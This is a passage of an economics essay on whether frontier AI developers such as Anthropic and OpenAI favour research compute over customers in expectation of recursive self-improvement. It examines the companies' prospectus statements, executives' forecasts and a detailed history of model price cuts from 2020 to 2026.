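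The test needs a date for the jump, preferably from someone outside the company. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 did better when it used more inference compute, which suggests that better AI researchers could use the same chips that serve customers. The volume of code is a less reliable measure of progress. Kwa (2026) estimated that an eightfold increase in the code merged at Anthropic meant researchers' output had more than doubled, provided each line was as good as before. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed about the conclusion.

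The test also needs regular figures on how the developer divides its compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track the compute they use for training, experiments, internal inference and external customers. Comparing internal with external inference would help distinguish automated research from ordinary growth. Chan and colleagues think companies probably track compute closely already but would consider the figures highly sensitive. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the figures, and companies may classify the same work differently.

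Annual accounts are too coarse for this test. They can also make a company with few customers look as if it expects recursive self-improvement or a single winner, because it spends little on inference and research takes up most of the total. Based on Epoch AI's figures, research made up about 60% of Anthropic's combined spending on research compute and inference in 2025. For the much smaller Chinese developer Z.ai, the share was about 95% in the first half of the year.

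OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that more detailed records exist. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the GPUs assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to the same kind of training for other models, so the GPUs mostly stayed in research. Fixed budgets for research teams would produce the same result, so a useful test would have to cover many months.

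OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. If its gross margin were 70%, that inference would cost about $180 to produce. OpenAI would be giving up $600 in revenue only if customers were waiting to buy the same capacity, so the test also needs records of unmet demand, such as waiting lists and refused orders.

Even with all these figures, other changes could produce a false result:

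- If better software halved the compute needed to serve customers, a developer could move from an even split to using three-quarters of its chips for research without serving anyone less. Sales and prices would show whether customers had lost out.
- The developer's total compute may grow, as OpenAI says its own has. Research can then expand without taking anything from customers.
- A model that is better at AI research is usually better at other work too, so demand probably won't stay the same. Higher demand would raise the price under either explanation. But it would also give an ordinary developer a reason to move chips towards customers, so a large move towards research would be stronger evidence of the expectation.
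- Some chips may not be suitable for a new use. Anthropic's stock market filing, quoted by Gan, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", but also warns that some of its infrastructure may turn out to be poorly suited to its needs.

The timing could also mislead an outsider. A developer that had long expected its models to become good at research might have moved the chips a year earlier, so the outsider would see no change when the models' research ability jumped.

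## What developers say they expect

The expectation explanation can be right only if at least some developers expect recursive self-improvement or a single winner. Anthropic has said the most about this, including in the prospectus for its share sale.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", his term for recursive self-improvement. He also interpreted the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

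In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. It says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The essay's timeline starts with people writing all the code, moves to agents that work for hours on their own, and ends with an undated stage called "Closing the loop", in which Claude continuously improves later versions of itself.

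The prospectus passages quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) are more cautious than Mowshowitz's summary. In one, Anthropic warns that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so misbehaviour by the models could damage that research. In another, it warns that AI could "concentrate power and wealth" within and between countries. This second warning is about society and doesn't mean that Anthropic expects to own the market.

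Even on Mowshowitz's reading, the point about rivals doesn't require a single winner. If automated researchers make every other developer twice as fast, a developer without them will fall behind, as would the only carmaker without robots.

*Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that growing use of Claude drives two loops, one that improves Claude and one that pays for further research. In the 8-unit model, the first loop is part of b, the extra benefit of each sale, and the second is the revenue that buys chips. A developer that believes in both loops has a reason to keep selling even if it values research compute very highly.

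The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are somewhat more credible than its earlier talk of existential risk. The website The State of AI argues that such talk used to carry little risk for Anthropic and helped its brand, whereas a company is legally liable for the risks it describes to investors. But a company is more likely to get into trouble for leaving a risk out than for including one that never materialises, and Anthropic's list takes up about 94 pages. The inclusion of recursive self-improvement shows that Anthropic considers it possible, but doesn't show that it considers it likely.

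A description of the business plan has a different bias, because it helps sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and played down the dangers. If so, it seems to have felt obliged to disclose its plan for recursive self-improvement. But some investors would find the plan exciting, and Anthropic may have included it to attract them.

Anthropic's founders could act on their beliefs even if most shareholders disagreed. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders who wanted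 more chips for customers and fewer for research would therefore find it hard to force that change.

### How close Anthropic thinks it is

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2026 that there was a better than 60% chance an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Spread evenly over the period, that is a chance of about 29% a year. At that risk, the $1 discount in the earlier example would return only about 65 cents. So if Clark's event made existing customers worthless, a developer that shared his forecast should stop offering that kind of discount. But if Anthropic's own model trained its successor, the company's customers might become more valuable.

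Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

The 26% estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate work done by models. Whether a model "led" the work is also partly a judgement about how much the human supervisor contributed. If the raters applied the same standard in both months, these problems cast less doubt on the rise from under 1% than on the 26% figure itself.

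The share of the work that Claude takes over is also different from the resulting speed-up. If a project takes 100 days of human work and Claude takes over 26 of them completely, people still have to do the other 74, so the project goes about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work to double the pace. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Still, a speed-up of this size would fit the August report.

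The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another Anthropic test, this one of research judgement. Anthropic checked whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This is better evidence about automated research than the amount of code Claude writes, because much of research is deciding what to try next. But Anthropic picked the difficult points, where a human is most likely to have chosen badly.

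By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI, rather than extra chips, must be a plausible cause. She thinks METR's investigation shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's uncertainty interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which is a wide range.

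Some critics think Anthropic's warnings are mainly a way to get ahead of competitors. 杨, in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因*, reports that some observers called the warnings marketing and that the investor David Sacks accused the company's leaders of seeking rules that would hurt cheaper open models. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight.

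METR's findings make the expectation hard to dismiss as marketing, since outside investigators also found that research was speeding up. The findings don't show who inside Anthropic acts on that expectation. 龙's *罕见！"AI巨头"呼吁全球暂停AI开发* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who says that an AI company isn't a single actor, because it has marketers, lawyers and investors to satisfy, as well as researchers who want the next model and people who sincerely worry about the future.

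### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI's internal goals were to have an automated research "intern" running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet them. Those GPUs could instead serve many customers, so the first goal alone implied a large opportunity cost.

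In 2025, Altman nevertheless put customers first when he talked about dividing up chips. When demand jumped after the release of GPT-5 that August, he published a ranking of who would get computing power over the next couple of months. Paying ChatGPT users came first, then existing demand from businesses that buy direct access to the models, then free users, and finally new demand from businesses. The list didn't include research, but OpenAI may have set aside its research chips in advance, as the ChinaTalk reader described, and ranked only who would get the rest.

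But OpenAI hasn't always put research ahead of customers. Altman also said in 2025 that the company had borrowed computing capacity from research to cope with the popularity of its image generator. These statements came before OpenAI reported in August 2026 how much its researchers were using AI agents, so its priorities may have changed since.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has been less certain about self-improvement. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said it remained to be seen whether AI could keep improving itself without a human involved. His company had already used AI to improve its own systems on a small scale. In May 2025, it reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini, had found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres. This recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also cut Gemini's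 training time by 1%.

The scheduling improvement is an example of AI research freeing chips that Google can use for any purpose, including serving customers. Google also has large search and cloud businesses, so the beliefs of Google DeepMind's chief executive about self-improvement are only one influence on how Google divides its chips.

### Earlier promises to investors

Sam Altman gave the clearest statement of the view that customers hardly matter in 2019. He said at an event run by StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money. He said it had told investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said that he really believed it.

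OpenAI started selling access to its models about a year later, in June 2020, so the belief was not enough to keep a developer out of the market. The plan lacked a way to pay for the research in the meantime.

In a 2023 document for investors, which TechCrunch reported on that April, Anthropic predicted that the companies that trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This is close to the winner-take-all premise, although it allows for several winners. The document was also a fundraising pitch, and Anthropic, which needed billions of dollars, stood to benefit if investors believed this was their last chance to invest.

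The prediction hasn't come true so far. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026. This suggests that a leading developer can't count on staying ahead, though it doesn't show that a newcomer could catch up, because OpenAI was already a leader. The prediction was about later generations of models, so 2026 is too early to rule it out.

Anthropic's 2026 essay makes a weaker version of the claim. In a passage about a possible pause in AI development, Anthropic warns that whoever keeps going while others stop could inherit the lead. That is a reason to fear falling behind even if the lead lasted only a few years.

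### Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They announced "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and planned to sell nothing until they had built it. They gave focus and safety as their reasons, arguing that without product cycles, short-term commercial pressure couldn't interfere with the work.

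Sutskever also compared research budgets in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His company had raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals, but he argued that the gap in what remained for research was much smaller than it looked, because the rivals spent much of their money on inference for customers and on staff who build products. This is the third premise of the claim, that serving customers uses up compute that research could have used, and Sutskever had acted on it.

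He could act on it because investors had supplied the money that other developers have to earn. Safe Superintelligence also had no customers to lose, so its example is weak evidence of whether a company with Anthropic's revenue would give up its customers. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes that revenue as $33 billion in nine months.

Even Sutskever wasn't fully committed to staying out of the market. He told Patel that the plan could change if superintelligence took longer than he hoped, and that there was a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. The first reason fits the theory well, because the longer the wait, the harder it is for a company to run on investors' money alone.

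The Chinese developer DeepSeek also says it is aiming for general AI, but it became known for low prices. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, cost 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, and larger Chinese companies soon cut their own prices. In an interview that July with the Chinese publication 暗涌, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that research on a new model design had lowered the company's costs, that it had set its price slightly above cost, and that he thought everyone should be able to afford AI. He said winning users wasn't the main aim.

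Liang says DeepSeek's low prices were a by-product of research. The design that made V2 cheap to run came from work DeepSeek was doing anyway for its next generation of models. A developer can therefore put research first and still offer better price-performance than competitors that care more about customers.

Liang also doubted that secrecy could protect a leader for long, and DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters. A developer that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to do so. Liang said DeepSeek's main problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Publication reduces the conflict between using those chips for customers and using them for research, because other companies can run DeepSeek's models on their own hardware and offer people cheap service.

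DeepSeek didn't depend on those customers for money either, because Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the research. Like Safe Superintelligence, it could have done without sales. The two companies also had similar goals, so the goal of building general AI can't explain why they treated customers differently.

### From expectation to price

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects very powerful AI soon, but he has explained why the company doesn't put everything into research. He told Patel in February 2026 that the returns to research compute diminish. A company that raises training from 50% to 70% of its budget gets 1.4 times as much training, but he argued that the extra money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

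Amodei's argument could fail if self-improvement sped up sharply. The Decoder describes the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's June essay as one in which compute is the only limit on the pace of progress. An extra chip might then be worth far more to a developer for research than any customer would pay for it.

Anthropic's executives don't talk as if that scenario has already arrived. Amodei warned in the same interview that a company that bought chips based on the most optimistic forecast could go bankrupt if its revenue came a year late. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said in June 2026 that Anthropic didn't want to buy more computing power than it could use effectively, according to 杨. She also described training as extremely capital-intensive and the stock market as a good way to pay for it. A developer that needs shareholders to fund its chips has a reason to show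 them growing sales.

Anthropic also has a reason to show investors that it is efficient. Its investor page lists a more than fourfold gain in compute efficiency among the financial highlights for the third quarter of 2026. According to 虎嗅网, the company told investors in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cuts the cost of a customer's task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

Such a saving benefits customers, but a developer that cared only about self-improvement would also want it if it freed chips for research.

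## Price records from 2020 to 2026

Customers have received some of these savings through lower prices. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 when it first sold access to the model in June 2020. By February 2025, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Google was selling Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, for $0.10 per million input tokens. The price fell 600-fold in under five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

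However, this compares the best model of 2020 with one of the cheapest of 2025. It shows that good AI became cheap, but not how the price of the best AI changed.

### The same score for less money

To compare like with like, we can measure the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that this cost has been falling about 13-fold a year. For some scores, it has fallen much faster than that average. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a fall of more than 80-fold a year.

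Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, which covered science, competition mathematics and bugs in real software. A model that halves its token price but writes twice as many tokens therefore counts as no cheaper. They then fitted an equation of this form:

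log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × (rescaled score) + c × (time in years)

The last coefficient, c, gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. If c were −2, the cost would fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year.

The main estimate leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. That makes sense if customers look for the best deal, but when Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the fall was only a little more than half as large. The software estimate is much less certain than the science estimate because it is based on only 21 prices for 19 models, compared with 138 prices for 93 models. The rate also depends on the score. On the science benchmark, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group.

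Both studies depend on benchmarks, and a developer can train a small model to do well on a familiar test. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score may therefore have fallen faster than the cost of useful work.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of falling prices. Companies that host the same open-weight model compete with each other, so they can't charge much more than the chips cost. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight prices fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Prices for closed models fell somewhat faster, and they attribute the difference to competition. On these figures, better technology accounts for most of the fall in prices, so a developer could have given its customers much better value every year without deciding to compete harder.

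### Higher scores for more money

Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. These models are often larger and generate many more tokens while they reason. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of abstract puzzles. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost fixed, scores on the science benchmark improved only about half as fast, so roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

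*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* uses 62 hand-compiled token prices from 2020 to early 2026. It sorts models by price per million input tokens into a flagship tier (above $5), a middle tier and an economy tier (below $0.50). It estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years in the economy tier, every 1.55 years in the middle tier and every 3.59 years in the flagship tier. The flagship curve explains only 3% of the variation in prices, so flagship prices show no steady trend. The other two curves also fit loosely, explaining 19% and 31% of the variation.

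Some of the apparent stability of flagship prices comes from sorting models by price, because a flagship that becomes cheap enough stops counting as one. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Opus 4 had cost $15 and $75, as The Decoder reported. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's top model, but at $5 it falls into the middle tier.

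The same study dates a change in the market to May 2024 and attributes the price declines after that to competition rather than technology. Of the many dates tested, this one showed the strongest break, with 16 prices before it and 44 after. The reported odds of such a break arising by chance are 1 in 200, but this overstates the certainty because testing many dates makes it easier to find a break by chance.

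The cause is harder to establish than the date, because technology and competition changed in the same month. In May 2024, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, which matched GPT-4 for $5 per million input tokens instead of $30, and DeepSeek entered the market with its own new model, V2, at $0.14. A later episode is better evidence for competition. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 a few months later. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* infers that the high price of reasoning had reflected market power instead of cost. This inference goes a little too far, because R1 may have been much cheaper to run than o1, but a price 96% lower does suggest that OpenAI's price included a generous margin.

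An invented example shows how all these findings can be true together:

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens used on the benchmark | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, year 1 | $10 | 10 million | $100 | 60% |
| Small model, year 2 | $1 | 12 million | $12 | 60% |
| Best model, year 2 | $10 | 50 million | $500 | 80% |

The cost of a 60% score falls more than eightfold, the cost of the record score rises fivefold, and the best model's token price stays the same. If more companies then start selling small models, the prices of those models will fall even faster while the best model's price stays at $10.

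We would expect this from an ordinary company that sells last year's quality cheaply and charges extra for the newest, but also from a developer that wants to keep its newest model scarce. The price changes of summer 2026 are more informative because they came close together and often came with a stated reason.

### June to September 2026

Economists use event studies to see how prices respond to a dated event, such as a rival's announcement. A good event study has a comparison group that the event didn't affect. No such group exists for AI developers, because they all faced the same rivals and the same market for chips. The timing of price changes can therefore suggest their causes but not prove them.

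The table combines the companies' price lists with a timeline from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Prices are in dollars per million tokens. The last column gives the price for the long working session described earlier, in which most of the text is cached, and again leaves out the fee for writing to the cache.

| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Example session |
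|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | 20.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 | 10.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.50 | 15.00 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 | 10.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, new price | 2.00 | 12.00 | 0.20 | 4.20 |
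| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 | 8.00 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 | 12.50 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | 20.00 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 | 6.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
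| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |

In three months, the session became about 90% cheaper on Luna, 71% cheaper on Sol and 40% cheaper on Opus. The last column assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which probably understates some of the improvement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives a 40% saving over Opus 5 for typical workloads. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, explains that this figure combines lower rates with fewer tokens per task. The new rates alone save 40% on the example session, but only 20% on work with no cached text.

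OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that Luna, at its July price, matched the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. The cost of that performance thus fell about 17-fold in a year, slightly faster than Epoch AI's average. Work done with Luna or Terra also began to use less of subscribers' allowances.

Some of these cuts look larger than they were because of the starting point chosen. Luna's opening price lasted only five weeks. OpenAI had at first offered the GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, according to an OpenAI announcement that Willison quotes. Sol's high price was also fairly new. gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens* reported in the spring that GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, and Sol kept that price. GPT-5.4 must have cost $2.50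 and $15, so GPT-6 Sol, at $2 and $10, was 60% to 67% cheaper than the June price but 20% to 33% cheaper than OpenAI's mainstream model had been before the spring increase.

GPT-6 Sol was also a dud, according to Woolf, who says that GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released a week later, was about as good as Astra. The later model is better evidence that the price of capability fell.

### Lower serving costs

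Both companies said they were passing on savings. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5", and OpenAI credited better inference and caching for the prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, as Franzen reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) gives more detail about the July cuts. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level software that runs models on the chips and improved it in other ways, which together cut the cost of serving by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on a small draft model that guesses the next few tokens. The large model can check several guesses at once, which is faster than writing each token itself, and the better draft model made writing tokens over 15% more efficient. OpenAI says that spreading requests more evenly across chips also reduced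 costs dramatically, but gives no figure.

If the two measured gains multiply, the cost per token falls by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.7). That would explain Terra's 20% price cut, but not Luna's 80% cut. If Luna's serving cost also fell by 30%, OpenAI could avoid a loss at the new price only if Luna had originally cost less than 29 cents to serve for every dollar charged. So either the June price included a very large markup, or OpenAI saved much more than it publicly reported, or it accepted a loss.

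The 8-unit model gives another reason to doubt that savings alone explain the cut. In that model, a seller with no rivals sets its price halfway between 10 and its cost per unit, so it passes on only half of any saving. A price that falls much faster than costs suggests that the seller is worried about losing customers.

The savings OpenAI measured were also mainly on Sol, and Sol's price stayed the same in July. OpenAI instead introduced a fast mode, which ran Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

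OpenAI's account suggests that AI research doesn't always compete with customers for chips, because Sol did a kind of AI research that made the service cheaper to run. A developer that cared only about self-improvement would want this work done too, but it could use the freed chips for research instead of lowering its prices. OpenAI cut prices by more than its published savings, which is better evidence of competition than the savings are.

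### Cheap models and close rivals

OpenAI's July cuts were largest where open-weight competition was strongest. Luna's price fell by 80%, Terra's fell by 20% and Sol's did not change. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked the cuts to pressure from cheap Chinese models and to customers who had come to care more about price than about having the best model.

In April, DeepSeek had released V4 Flash, an open-weight model, at $0.14 per million input tokens, $0.28 per million output tokens and less than a third of a cent per million cached tokens. The example session costs about 13 cents on V4 Flash. The same session cost 17 times as much on Luna at its June price and about 3.3 times as much after the July cut. On GPT-6 Luna, it costs 1.6 times as much. Woolf points to a chart that OpenAI published with the July cut, on which Luna at its old price would have done worse than DeepSeek's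 larger V4 Pro.

DeepSeek's low prices were already two months old when OpenAI chose Luna's opening price, so they can't by themselves explain why OpenAI changed its mind five weeks later. By then, OpenAI had seen how customers responded to prices of $1 and $6, and more competitors had arrived. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes eight days in which Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developer Moonshot all released cheap and capable models. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Opus 4.8, which the article still treats as Anthropic's leading model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about to become open-weight, though with 2.8 trillion parameters it was expensive to run.

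Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within hours of each other on 22 September. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the two were in a price war that was making it harder for them to make money from AI.

The prices themselves are stronger evidence of rivalry than the release dates:

- In August, OpenAI cut Sol to $4 and $20. A month later, Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20.
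- Sonnet 5 cost $2 and $10. OpenAI later chose the same prices for GPT-6 Sol.
- Anthropic set the cached rate for Opus 5.5 at 5% of the input rate, half the usual share. A week later, OpenAI did the same with GPT-6.1 Sol.
- Google scheduled the introductory price of its Gemini 4 Argon model to rise to $4 and $20 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

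These companies run models of different sizes on different chips, so their costs are very unlikely to be identical. When they charge identical prices, they have probably looked at each other's prices to set their own. This doesn't always help customers, because a developer that knows its rival will match any price cut has less reason to make one. Matching a rival can also mean raising a price, as Google planned to do.

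The companies have also tested the market with temporary prices. Anthropic introduced Sonnet 5 at a temporary discount, then made the discount permanent on 10 August. OpenAI promised to keep its lower price for GPT-5.6 Sol until at least 21 November, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on its developer forum. Such discounts could be penetration pricing, but any company that wants people to try a new product might offer them.

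### Capacity and share sales

OpenAI cut its prices on 30 July, a day after its engineers wrote that demand was growing faster than capacity, so more chips do not easily explain the cuts. New chips should also have made large models cheaper, since these use the most computing power per token, but Sol was the only GPT-5.6 model whose price OpenAI did not change.

A shortage of chips could explain this pattern better than a surplus. Luna needs much less computing power than Sol, so every customer who moves from Sol to Luna frees some chips. If a job takes 10 units of compute on Sol and 1 on Luna, and a price cut moves 100 jobs to Luna, OpenAI can run 900 more Luna jobs on the same hardware. The same reasoning applies to Opus 5.5, which can take over much of Fable's work. Anthropic raised its usage limits for customers on the day it released Opus 5.5, which is consistent with its having found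 a cheaper way to serve them.

This explanation applies however the developer uses the chips it frees. A company that wanted them for research would also have reason to steer customers towards a smaller model. Customers would still get a better deal, as they would from the developer that keeps its large model for internal use and sells a distilled one.

The coming share sales are the hardest explanation to test because they could push prices either way. Investors want growth, which favours price cuts, and healthy margins, which discourage them. Big Technology said the price war had come at the worst possible time for OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) noted in October that both companies needed to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sustainable, and that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic. Losing customers to a rival just before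 a listing would look bad, so Anthropic may have been more willing than usual to match cuts. We would expect prices to rise again after the share sales if the listings were the main reason for the cuts, but to stay low if the main reasons were lower costs and competition.

### What the cuts cost Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33 billion, an average of $11 billion a quarter, and it was probably higher than that in the third quarter because the company was growing quickly. The cuts therefore cost it no more than about 5% of third-quarter revenue.

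The full effect will be larger, because Opus 5.5 came out nine days before the quarter ended and the lower cached rate for Fable applied for only a month. Both changes matter a great deal to customers who run agents. Anthropic says cached input makes up most of the cost of such work. If it made up 60% of a customer's bill, the 75% cut in Fable's cached rate would reduce the bill by 45%. Woolf puts the saving at 70% to 75%, which would require cached input to be nearly the whole bill.

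Customers also buy more when prices fall, which makes up for some of the lost revenue. Woolf cites data from Vercel's gateway in which the average cost per token fell to 43% of its April level by October while total spending rose, so customers must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Lower prices can't explain all of that increase, since the models had improved and people were finding new uses for them. The average cost also falls when customers switch to a cheaper model, even if no developer has changed its prices.

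In the 8-unit model, a developer that starts to value research more raises its price and serves fewer customers. Anthropic instead cut prices in months when it was also saying publicly that its models were speeding up its research. A developer that expects self-improvement could still have made these cuts if it needed the revenue for research or needed to keep customers from a rival. So the $600 million is good evidence that Anthropic hadn't stopped caring about price, but we can't infer from it whether the company expects self-improvement.

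### Prices at the top

Competition was much weaker for the most expensive models. OpenAI priced Astra at $10 and $50, matching Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic did cut Fable's cached rate by 75%, which reduced the cost of the example session from $20 to $12.50. OpenAI responded with cheaper caching for its mid-range model, Sol, but not for Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists Sol's cached rate at $0.10 and Astra's still at $1.

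List prices for top models have both fallen and risen since mid-2025. Anthropic's top model cost $75 per million output tokens in mid-2025 and $25 after the release of Opus 4.5. Anthropic then introduced Fable, a tier above Opus, at $50, and Fable 5.2 costs $40. The price of a developer's best model can double when the developer adds a larger, better one, even though customers who keep using the old model pay no more than before.

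Developers have also offered the quality of their most expensive models at lower prices within weeks. Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it says performs as well on most work and costs 60% less per token. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Opus 5.5 did better on some tests of long, independent tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days after Astra and describes it as nearly as intelligent for a fifth of the price. If both use the same number of tokens, the example session costs $20 on Astra and $3 on GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer that wanted to deny customers the abilities of its best released model would have no reason to offer similar abilities at a lower price.

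Versioning can explain why the top price stays high, but it also predicts that a better cheap model will eventually lower the top price. In the earlier example, a law firm valued the best model's work at $50 and the small model's at $12, and paid almost $48 for the best one. Suppose the small model improves until the firm values its work at $40. At a price of $10, the small model now leaves the firm $30 better off, so the firm won't pay more than $20 for the best one.

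Anthropic's prices fit this prediction fairly well. It released a strong Opus and then a cheaper Fable, although Fable 5.2 may cost less to run. OpenAI released a strong Sol and kept Astra at $10 and $50. It may have found enough customers who will pay five times as much for slightly better work. Or Astra may use so many chips that OpenAI is happy for most customers to choose Sol, leaving more chips for other customers or for research.

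## Accounts and contracts for computing power

No frontier developer publishes regular figures on how it divides its compute between customers and research. Outsiders have to infer the split from press reports, electricity use and the documents companies file before selling shares.

### Where OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute went

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of research compute in 2024, and that less than a tenth of it went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to research and experiments, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers.

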